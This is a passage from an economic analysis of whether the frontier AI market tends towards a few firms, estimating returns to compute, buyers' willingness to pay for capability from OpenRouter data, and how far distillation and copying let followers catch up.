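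Chess is an example of a measure with a ceiling. More computing power still produces stronger chess programs, but a cheap phone can already beat any human, so someone who only wants an opponent they can't beat has no reason to pay for more. For such buyers, the cost of each further increase in quality rises without limit. γ then rises with quality, and a growing market makes room for more firms. How many AI buyers are like this depends on v.

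### Gains that come to everyone with time

AI has improved much faster than extra training compute alone would explain. If every lab gets the same better algorithms and cheaper chips, the price of quality, a, falls for all of them, and the number of firms hardly changes. Only gains that a lab gets by outspending its rivals belong in r.

Ho and colleagues separated the effect of compute from that of better algorithms and data by estimating the effect of compute within families of models that share the same training methods. They attributed 0.30 of the annual 0.55-unit improvement to better algorithms and data, which leaves about 0.25 for compute. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the figure is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

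Someone who plotted the best models' capability against their training compute alone would attribute all 0.55 units to compute and get an r of about 1.35 instead of 0.62. This mistake would make γ look less than half as large as it is, and the market look more prone to concentration than it is.

OpenAI's new error figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) studied how well 13 OpenAI models predicted the same sample of the company's own code. Error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took the figures as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued.

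They count against the idea that a lab's efforts have stopped producing improvements. But they can't show how much of the acceleration came from each of compute, better algorithms and timing. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of delayed improvements at once. Spread over the whole period since late 2022, the fall averages roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate rather than seven times.

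The sample of code was also small. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, but calls this unlikely. It also notes that error barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

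Epoch AI found a similar effect on its index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. The Meta models behind the estimate of 0.62 were not reasoning models, so nobody knows whether compute for reinforcement learning brings the same returns.

Some algorithms also help large labs more than small ones, even when they are public, because their efficiency gains grow with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. The numbers are invented, but they give an idea of the size of the effect. Gains this large would raise r by about 11%, from 0.62 to 0.69.

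### The final training run or the whole research budget

The estimates of r so far refer to the compute in a final training run, but a lab also pays for experiments, failed runs and researchers. Sutton's quality spending includes all of these.

Final training runs are surprisingly small. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said many of them used far fewer. These totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), though a reply there noted that the largest models may still have exceeded 10^26 operations.

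Gundlach and colleagues price 2021 hardware at a dollar per 10^17 operations. If chips have improved 1.4-fold a year since then, 10^26 operations now cost a little under $200 million. That is small next to Anthropic's quarterly compute bill of nearly $10 billion, though much of that bill is for serving customers. At OpenAI, final runs took only about a tenth of research compute in 2024.

A lab in that position could double its final run by adding 10% to its research compute. With an r of 0.62, the time horizon would become 54% longer, which looks like a bargain. That labs do not keep doing this suggests that experiments pay at least as well, or that larger models cost too much to serve. (The bargain would also get worse each time, because the final run would become a larger part of the budget.)

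Experiments increase capability by leading to better algorithms. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability in recent years, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes around 60% or 80% of overall progress to algorithms, and counts compute for experiments among the inputs to better algorithms. So part of the progress that seems to come with time is the result of labs' spending.

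The biggest unknown in r is how much of a lab's algorithmic progress comes from its own spending. Suppose that research spending grows in step with the size of final runs, and that Ho and colleagues' split of the annual gain holds. If a lab's own spending produces none of its algorithmic progress, r stays at 0.62. If it produces half, r is about 1, and if it produces all of it, r is about 1.35.

More recent figures give a higher upper limit for r. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons now double every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year, while compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic grows three- to fourfold. Attributing all of this improvement to spending gives an r between 1.7 and 2.1. This must be too high, because it counts gains from cheaper chips and published research as results of each lab's own spending.

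Comparing labs at a single moment gives a lower figure. If a follower spends a tenth as much as the leader and is six months behind, then at the current pace the leader's time horizon is about three times as long, so r is 0.5. But followers can copy some of the leader's work, so this comparison understates what the leader's spending would buy if nobody could copy it.

### A range for r

Most of these estimates for time horizon fall between 0.4 and 2, and values between 0.6 and 1 fit the evidence best. Doubling the time horizon would take 5.7 times the spending at 0.4, two to three times the spending between 0.6 and 1, and 1.4 times the spending at 2.

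The range is a judgement rather than a statistical confidence interval. Its lower half relies on a small sample of twelve models, all from one company and much weaker than today's best. The upper half depends on how much algorithmic progress each lab funds on its own, which outsiders can't observe. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and returns could be quite different in law or medicine. If the simple theory of independent errors were right, r would be only about 0.155, and doubling the time horizon would take almost 90 times the spending.

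## Measuring how much more buyers pay for a better model

A lab that doubles its model's time horizon gains only if customers pay more for the improvement or switch from rivals to get it. In the formula γ = 1/(r × v), v is the percentage rise in what buyers will pay for 1% more capability. Sales data suggest that v is roughly 0.7 to 1 among software developers who can switch models easily. It is probably much lower for simple tasks, and nobody has good data on large companies with long contracts.

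### Better for everyone or better for some

Products are *vertically differentiated* when all buyers agree on which is better. At the same price, everyone would take the laptop with the longer battery life. Products are *horizontally differentiated* when buyers disagree, as they do about ice cream flavours. Sutton's mechanism depends on vertical differentiation, because a firm that outspends its rivals must be able to win customers from all of them.

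Sutton's *Technology and market structure* (1998) gives flowmeters as an example of an industry where this fails. Flowmeters measure how fast a liquid or gas moves through a pipe. Their makers spend heavily on research, yet the industry never became very concentrated. Times Higher Education counted nine flowmeter technologies. An electromagnetic meter needs a liquid that conducts electricity, so it works for water but not for oil or gas. An oil company will buy another type of meter however much a firm spends on improving the electromagnetic one. Each technology has its own submarket, and a firm can lead one without threatening firms in the others.

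Vahaly explains that, in Sutton's account, escalation depends on how much research raises what buyers will pay and how closely the submarkets are linked. Colour film is Sutton's contrasting example, in which outspending rivals was profitable.

The boundaries between submarkets can also move. According to Control Global's *Flowmeters*, sales of magnetic, ultrasonic and Coriolis meters (the last of which measure flow from the movement of a vibrating tube) rose sharply between 2002 and 2022, while sales of turbine and positive displacement meters fell. Buyers moved from cheap meters to more accurate, expensive ones, so some of the old technologies were less protected from competition than they had seemed.

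AI has submarkets too, such as programming, translation and legal work. But one general-purpose model can serve all of them, whereas no improvement would let an electromagnetic meter measure gas. A lab that spends more on a better model can therefore gain customers in several submarkets at once. How many it gains depends on whether customers want the extra capability.

### What buyers choose when cheap models are available

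The best public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to most AI models and can switch between them by changing one line of text. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combined OpenRouter's data with usage records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. It found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, but consistently handled less than 30% of tokens. At a tenth of the price, 30% of tokens would account for about 4% of spending.

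The cheap models haven't taken most of the market, which suggests that benchmark scores miss some of what buyers want. Closed models may be more reliable, which would still be vertical differentiation. Or buyers may distrust some developers or prefer a particular model's style, both of which would be horizontal differentiation. The data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Buyers have also spent much of the saving from falling prices on better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of 2023's best capability had fallen about a thousandfold, yet the average price paid per token had stayed roughly constant. The later journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, reports that the token-weighted median intelligence score of models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. This is the pattern Sutton's theory requires, since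 customers satisfied with the old quality would have kept it and paid less.

But at least 90% of tokens came from models that scored well below the best available on intelligence. Programmers used models close to the frontier, while people mostly used much weaker ones for role-play and translation. No model was the most popular for every task, and models with similar scores were often the favourites for different tasks.

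*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found a similar split, with closed models used for high-value tasks and open ones for large volumes of lower-value work. It also found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5–0.7% more, and concluded that buyers care little about price. Comparing different models probably understates how much buyers care, because expensive models tend to be better. Demirer and colleagues removed most of the difference in quality by comparing different sellers of the same model, and found that a 10% price cut raised usage by slightly more than 10%.

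In June 2026, businesses were complaining about their AI bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* reported that one company had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, and that 40% of nearly 1,000 companies surveyed by the consultancy Bain had cut costs by less than 10% with AI. One chief executive called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential". Yet Anthropic's annual revenue was heading for nearly $50 billion. Complaints and surveys are weaker evidence than purchases, and a company can cut its bill by sending only its easy tasks to a cheap model.

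Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* models a market in which buyers with low-value uses take the open-weight model, those with high-value uses stay with the premium one, and the premium seller cuts prices for the buyers in between. If real buyers divide this way, cheap models limit what leaders can charge for ordinary work, but leaders can still earn more by being best at difficult work.

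### How fast customers leave an older model

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales of 358 model versions on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A frontier version typically lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Its price and capability hardly changed in that time, so customers left because better alternatives had arrived.

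Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue on the platform in early 2025, but lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. These customers moved to a better model from the same developer, so rivals did not gain from the switch. Demirer and colleagues likewise found that new Sonnet models took most of their customers from older ones. Across frontier versions, however, Zhang and colleagues attributed about four-fifths of the lost share to newer models from other developers. They attributed a tenth to a third to successors from the same developer, depending on how closely a developer's models substitute for one another.

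Frontier versions lost share as they aged, but those still on sale after a year earned about as much as before, because OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year. Even so, an entrant that matched a year-old model would be offering the equivalent of one that most of these customers had already stopped using.

The speed also varied greatly by use, and so did the effect of capability on sales. Zhang and colleagues measured capability in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely models differ:

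| Use | Share of tokens | Weeks for a frontier model to lose half its share | Sales multiplied by one standard deviation more capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 | 21 |
| Technology | 22% | 14 | 8 |
| Science | 10% | 15 | 6 |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 | 9 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 | 9 |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 | 5 |
| Translation | 0.9% | no decline | 6 |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 | 1.7 |

A coding agent has to complete many steps correctly, so its developers have a strong reason to upgrade. A trivia app gains little from a model that can work for another ten hours, and the estimated effect of capability on sales for trivia was too small to distinguish from zero. The translation result is harder to interpret because developers were still adopting new versions for most of each version's first year, which hides any later decline.

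OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models. They don't include large companies with negotiated contracts or people using the labs' own apps. Zhang and colleagues expect the large companies to switch more slowly, but think app users switch at least as fast, because an app usually changes its default model when a new one comes out.

### Putting a number on γ

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how buyers trade capability against price. Across the whole platform, the coefficient on capability is 2.74, so a model that is one standard deviation more capable sells about 15 times as much (e^2.74). A 1% higher price lowers a small model's sales by λ percent. A buyer is therefore equally happy with a model that is one standard deviation better and costs e^(2.74/λ) times as much.

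The value of λ is uncertain. A direct comparison of models gives 0.69, which implies that buyers would pay 53 times as much for a model one standard deviation better. That is hard to believe, and Zhang and colleagues warn that unmeasured quality pushes this estimate of λ down. Sales after actual price changes suggest 0.87, with a margin of error that extends to about 1.5. Working backwards from the prices sellers choose gives about 1.4 to 2. Buyers would pay about 7 times as much if λ is 1.4, and about 4 times as much if it is 2.

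To get v, we need to express a standard deviation as a change in time horizon. The frontier improved by 1.03 standard deviations a year in Zhang and colleagues' data. The annual improvement that Ho and colleagues found implies a time horizon about 7.6 times as long. Dividing one rate by the other in logarithms, one standard deviation corresponds to a horizon about 7.2 times as long. So v is about 1 if λ is 1.4, and about 0.7 if λ is 2. (The two studies cover different periods. With the more recent pace of tenfold a year, v would be about 0.6 to 0.9.)

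The previous evidence put r, the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more spending, between 0.6 and 1. Combining the two ranges gives a γ between 1 and 2.4. In terms of a tenfold increase in spending:

| Effect of ten times the spending on what buyers will pay | Cost exponent γ | Firms in a very large market |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much | 1 | 2.0 |
| Twice as much | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 20% more | 12.6 | 8.2 |

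The estimates imply that a tenfold increase in spending multiplies what developers on OpenRouter will pay by 2.6 to 10. These developers therefore fall between the first two rows, with a limit of 2.0 to 2.8 firms. Trivia apps and other buyers for whom last year's model is good enough belong in the last row or below it.

The limit for OpenRouter's developers is probably too low, because Sutton's formula assumes that they all choose the product with the most quality per dollar. Their actual choices are more varied, and Zhang and colleagues' estimates allow for that. The estimates also allow a test that does not depend on λ, which is whether a small firm's sales rise by more than 1% when it increases its spending by 1%. If they do, outspending rivals is profitable however many firms there are, so the market cannot fragment. If sales rise by less than 1%, small firms can survive alongside big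 spenders.

The conversion above implies that 1% more spending raises a small firm's sales by 2.74 × r/1.97 percent, or 1.39r, where 1.97 is the natural logarithm of 7.2. The rise exceeds 1% when r is above 0.72, a value within the plausible range. This threshold is 0.65 for programming alone, 0.96 for technology, 1.3 for legal work, and 3.6 for trivia. The trivia threshold is far above any estimate of r.

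If x is the percentage rise in a small firm's sales and profit margins stay the same, extra spending breaks even when there are x/(x − 1) equal firms. When r is 1, x is 1.39 and the limit is 3.6 firms. When r is 0.6, x is 0.83 and there is no limit.

So programming, which is half of the traffic, looks more like a natural oligopoly than the other uses do, but the evidence is not strong enough to be sure. When Zhang and colleagues added later data, which list only the fifty largest models in each use, the effect of capability fell in every use, and the r required in programming rose to about 1. Time horizons on software tasks may also be a poor measure of what lawyers or translators want.

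### What a lab with no rivals would spend

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, approach the same question from the lab's side. They ask how large a model a profit-maximising firm would train if it had a monopoly. Each potential buyer needs some minimum quality before the model is useful, so a better model attracts more buyers and the firm can charge more. The price of a token is

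p = ω × f(q) − δ × t

Here q is the model's quality, t is the number of tokens sold, and ω and δ set the scale. The function f determines how fast extra quality loses its value to buyers:

f(q) = (1 − q^(−η))/η

Hao and Merrill call this exponent γ, but this report calls it η to distinguish it from the cost exponent. At η = −1, the price rises linearly with quality. At η = 0, f becomes the logarithm of quality. When η is above zero, there is a limit to what buyers will pay, however high the quality.

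Quality rises roughly as the 0.3 power of model size, as long as training data grow in proportion. Doubling a model's size therefore raises quality by about 23%. It also doubles the computing cost of each token sold and quadruples the cost of training, because the larger model also trains on twice as much data.

We can combine this with Zhang and colleagues' median gross margin of 73%, the share of the price left after serving costs. Suppose the price is 1, the serving cost is 0.27, and η = −1, the value most favourable to spending. The firm can then charge 34% more for the larger model and sell 9% more tokens, but its serving cost per token doubles, so profit before training rises by only 19%. The best level of training spending is about 17% of that profit, or 12% of revenue. If the gross margin were below 54%, a larger model would lower profit even if training were free.

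Hao and Merrill compared their theory with the actual growth of training, which they put at fivefold a year. At η = 0, their theory allows growth of at most about 4.1-fold a year, so they concluded that labs were increasing training too fast. Fivefold growth would be justified only if η were about −0.77 or lower, which would mean that extra quality loses very little of its value to buyers.

However, their formula gives spending in dollars, while the fivefold trend is in computing operations. They assume that a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations each year, so fivefold growth in operations is only 3.65-fold growth in dollars. That is below their limit at η = 0, and the break-even value from their general formula rises from −0.77 to −0.62. So there is less reason to think that labs are overspending than the paper suggests. But spending below the limit isn't necessarily profitable, because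 the limit is only an upper bound.

Ten times the training compute raises what buyers will pay by 41% at η = −1 and by 30% at η = −0.77. These figures correspond to a γ of 6.7 and 8.7, and to limits of about five and six firms, more than the OpenRouter data suggest. One reason is that Hao and Merrill base quality on prediction error, which responds much less to compute than time horizon does. They also leave out rivals. A monopolist with a better model gains only new buyers or more spending from existing ones, whereas a competing lab also wins customers from other labs.

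Their theory also predicts, as Sutton's does, that a firm will use a saving on data to build a better model. When the supply of data is fixed and the firm uses all of it, making every token twice as useful leads it to train a model twice as large and spend twice as much on training.

### When better models cost more to run

Sutton's theory is about sunk spending, but it is compatible with large serving costs, which are what an AI lab pays for computing each time someone uses its model. In the version with three equal firms, the price is 1.5 times the cost of each unit, so that cost is 67% of revenue. On OpenRouter, the gross margin is 73%, so serving costs are only 27% of revenue.

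The theory is weaker if serving cost rises with quality. If a lab improves its model only by scaling up training, ten times the compute produces a model about 3.2 times as large, and each token costs about 3.2 times as much to produce. On the earlier estimates, buyers would pay 2.6 to 10 times as much for it. At the top of that range, value still rises 3.2-fold relative to serving cost, which gives a γ of 2 and a limit of 2.6 firms. At the bottom, serving cost rises faster than value, so the lab gains nothing from the larger model and the market can fragment.

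Reasoning models have a similar problem. They produce more tokens for each task, so per-token price lists make them look cheaper than they are. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning models had about a seventh of the sales of other models with the same capability and price per token. They interpret this as buyers responding to the higher cost of a finished task.

The bottom of the range is probably too pessimistic, because labs can improve a model without making it larger, by finding better algorithms or training a small model on a large one's output. The average price paid on OpenRouter fell by about 17% a year while capability rose, though cheaper chips explain some of the drop. Competition to cut serving costs can also keep the number of firms small, as Ellickson showed.

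Cost per use is a reason to expect more firms than sunk costs alone imply, especially for work where buyers compare bills closely. An entrant could also attract those buyers with a new method that made its model much cheaper to run, even if the model were no more capable, as long as the leaders could not quickly adopt the method.

### Customers who stay for other reasons

*Up the Stack*, by Narayanan and Kapur, argues that the best models are already close to interchangeable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all remain near the frontier, and software that routes requests between models makes switching easy. Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push the price of using a model down towards the cost of running it. They therefore think labs will have to sell products that customers find hard to leave in order to make lasting profits.

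The similarity of the leading models is weak evidence against escalation. In Sutton's model, the surviving firms' products are also equal in quality, because each firm has spent enough to keep up with the others. A better test is how many customers a lab would lose if it stopped improving its models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a leading developer would lose about 87% of its share on OpenRouter in a year if it stopped releasing new models.

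If prices did fall that far, labs could not recover their training costs, and fewer could stay at the frontier. Narayanan and Kapur expect this pressure to matter most after expensive training runs stop producing much better models. At that point, an entrant might catch up technically but make little profit selling access to its model.

Labs can keep customers in several ways. An assistant accumulates a company's documents, past conversations and working methods, which are difficult to move. Microsoft and Google can bundle AI into office software that companies already buy. People also become attached to a particular model, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users complained. Contracts that commit a customer to a minimum spend can make leaving expensive, but labs may offer them for another reason. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin found that such contracts can be the most profitable way to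 price models for buyers with different needs, even if the seller isn't trying to lock them in.

Usage data so far give more evidence that buyers concentrate on one supplier than that they find it hard to leave. Demirer and colleagues found that over half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others concentrated more than 90% of their usage on one. That could reflect habit or satisfaction with the best model for the job. Zhang and colleagues estimated that OpenRouter customers make half of their eventual move to a better model in about five and a half weeks. A new frontier model typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week.

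If customers do begin to stay with a lab because of its products, labs will have less reason to compete by building better models. Suppose r is 1, so that 1% more spending raises a small lab's sales by 1.39%. If 30% of customers would never switch, the same increase in spending raises sales by only 0.97%, and outspending rivals is no longer profitable by itself. The market could then support more labs according to the sales test, but a newcomer could compete for only 70% of the customers.

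Leading firms may also move the money from models to products. Connecting an assistant to a hospital's records or a bank's internal systems takes engineers, testing and security work, and this also counts as spending on quality if customers pay more for the result. An entrant with cheaper data would then have to match the leaders' products as well as their models, and using less training data would do little to reduce the cost of those products.

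## Measuring how much of a leader's work rivals can copy

The estimates of γ so far assume that a lab keeps the benefit of its spending. If much of that benefit reaches rivals before sales begin, γ is effectively higher and the market can support more firms. Copying is a stronger reason to expect entry than cheaper data is, because an entrant that can extract what it needs from the model a leader sells does not need to collect the leader's data at any price.

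### Extracting data from a public model

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that models have improved mainly because labs gave them more and better data, not because they learn more from each example. Labs buy some of that data from experts, often hundreds for a single skill, and make more through reinforcement learning, by training models on their own successful attempts at a task.

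A rival can skip most of this work by buying access to the leader's model, as any software developer can, sending it tasks and training its own model on the answers. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called *distillation*. The answers reflect much of what the leader's data taught the model, but they do not reveal the leader's training tricks or design details. Patel argues that if tricks were driving progress, followers would find it harder to catch up than they do. He cites the fact that open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones.

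Copying this way costs very little by the standards of frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, one of the Chinese developers Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude, may have collected about 100 billion tokens. Prices in Willison (2026), *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, put Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens. At that price, 100 billion tokens would cost $2 million, whereas Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025.

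The short lag is weaker evidence for Patel's explanation than he suggests, because methods spread quickly too. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months. Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains also counts against Patel, although estimates such as the one by Ho and colleagues do not separate better algorithms from better data. The earlier experiment with small models supports Patel, because better text saved more compute than better training recipes did.

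Patel's argument is also a reason for entrants to be less confident that data-efficient methods will help them. Such a method would itself be a training trick. If tricks are as hard to copy as he says, and a leader finds this one first, followers will have more trouble catching up than they do now. If an entrant finds it first, rivals will have the same trouble copying it.

### Three ways to make up for less compute

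In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by using that compute more efficiently. Such a lab can invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods or distil the leaders' models. Only invention can put it ahead, because the other two options depend on copying a lab that is already ahead.

The lab closes the gap only if it gains more than the leaders do, whichever route it takes. For example, a method that makes every lab's compute twice as useful does not change a tenfold gap.

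Epoch AI expects the leading firms to invent new methods faster than their rivals, if anything, because they have more compute and can pay researchers more. Testing methods takes compute, and the benefits of some appear only in large models. Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, produced the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. Junior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, roughly twice what the Chinese lab DeepSeek pays, even after adjusting for living costs. Scarcity also encourages invention, however. DeepSeek developed a way to reduce the memory that a model needs while it runs, and a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt at a task against other attempts at the same task. A small lab can also more easily risk trying an untested method, because a failed training run costs it less.

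Reproducing a method is easier than inventing it, partly because the copier knows that it works. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew little more than its broad design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold used about half the compute and scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%.

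Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving its own model in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend far more compute on experiments than on final runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy the results. Leaders learn from their rivals too, by reading their papers and hiring researchers from them. Epoch AI doubts that reproduction makes up for anything like a tenfold gap.

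### What a smaller model keeps

Distillation passes the test best, because a leader has little to gain from a weaker model's outputs. Strictly, distillation means training a model on the probabilities that a stronger model assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders normally see only the stronger model's answers, but these are often enough to train on.

DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, provides a good test of how much a smaller model can absorb. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, to distil R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. AIME is a maths competition, MATH is a larger set of maths problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The sizes are the parameters that each model uses per token:

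| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH with a twenty-fifth of the parameters. But it loses nearly two-thirds of R1's score on AIME, and its 33.8% on GPQA is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Looking only at MATH would make the smallest model seem much closer to R1 than it is.

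Evidence on broader ability is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet human judges preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. Smaller models did noticeably worse on some other tests, especially those that require a lot of knowledge.

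Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but does not close it. Training on a leader's answers also does not replace reinforcement learning, so a rival still has to pay for tasks and for the compute its model uses to attempt them.

### DeepSeek's cheap model

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, American technology shares fell sharply. It looked to many investors as though a small lab could match the leaders for very little money. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 at 130 days behind the first proprietary model with the same score.

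Much of the dispute over the cost was about what to count. DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, and left out earlier research and experiments. Magic's $500,000 model is easy to misread in the same way, by mistaking the cost of one run for that of a whole research programme. A summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Epoch AI's later estimates of training compute suggest a smaller advantage, with 4 × 10^24 operations for R1 and a guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

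Any developer that waited would have gained some of that tenfold saving. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it falls by a factor of 1.9 in 130 days. The remaining factor of about five reflects DeepSeek's own inventions, the methods and outputs it copied, and any error in the guess about o1. Nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much each contributed. Some analysts' comparisons of the words that models overuse suggest that DeepSeek trained first on OpenAI's outputs and later on Google's, but Epoch AI was unsure how much weight to give this evidence.

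R1 affected other developers first. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason. The effect on paying customers took longer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) even wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They took two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, much more seriously, because these can do many of the coding tasks that had taken Anthropic's annual revenue past $65 billion. Although R1 arrived only about four months after o1, followers took roughly another year and a half to threaten the leaders' best business.

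### Accusations of copying

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The labs concentrated on Claude's best skills, such as coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

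At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the figure behind Epoch AI's estimate, MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion tokens and DeepSeek only 1.5 billion. DeepSeek's total would be less than half of what it needed to distil R1 into the Qwen models. A small amount of well-chosen data can still help, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, but copying on this scale is unlikely to explain most of DeepSeek's progress.

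Anthropic says the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but it published counts of exchanges, not measurements of how much any model improved. It also campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, and its case is easier to make if Chinese progress comes from copying.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Alibaba did not respond to Chen and Zhang's request for comment. In September, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

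China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless, and its spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Beijing had already accused American firms of training on Chinese models, as Deccan Chronicle reported in July (*Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). Some independent researchers also doubted the allegations, saying they saw no evidence that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 and pointing to its technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

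The number of frontier labs depends only on how well distillation works, though much of this argument is about whether it is legitimate. The lag between leaders and followers is better evidence of how well it works than the accusations are.

### How far behind the followers are

Raschka placed models on a common index and looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag depends on when in the release cycle one measures it. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier.

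Open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index since January 2026. The gap is longer in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for October. For slightly older models, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

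The measured lag also depends on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, and a lab that distils answers to popular kinds of problem will do best on those kinds. A company with unusual work can probably expect a lag closer to eight to ten months.

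A lag in months can be converted into a gap in capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can. At METR's more recent pace, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, Kimi's 93-day lag corresponds to a ratio of 1.8, and a lag of six and a half months corresponds to a ratio of 3.5.

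This gives a rough check on Epoch AI's guess about distillation. If a three-month lag means the leader's time horizon is 1.8 times as long, then with an r of 0.62 the leader's advantage is worth 2.6 times the training compute. A follower with that lag and a tenth of the leader's compute must be making up a factor of almost four in other ways, which fits Epoch's "several times". But if the true lag is six and a half months, the leader's advantage is worth 7.5 times the compute, and the follower is making up a factor of only 1.3. The estimated effect of copying therefore depends heavily on which test measures the lag.

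Even a three-month lag matters a lot for sales. If v is between 0.7 and 1, an AI model three months behind has 55–66% of the leaders' quality. In the hand-solved economic model with three equal leaders, a newcomer needs more than two-thirds of their quality to sell anything. Real followers do make sales, but mostly to customers who do not need the best AI model.

### What a few months' lead is worth

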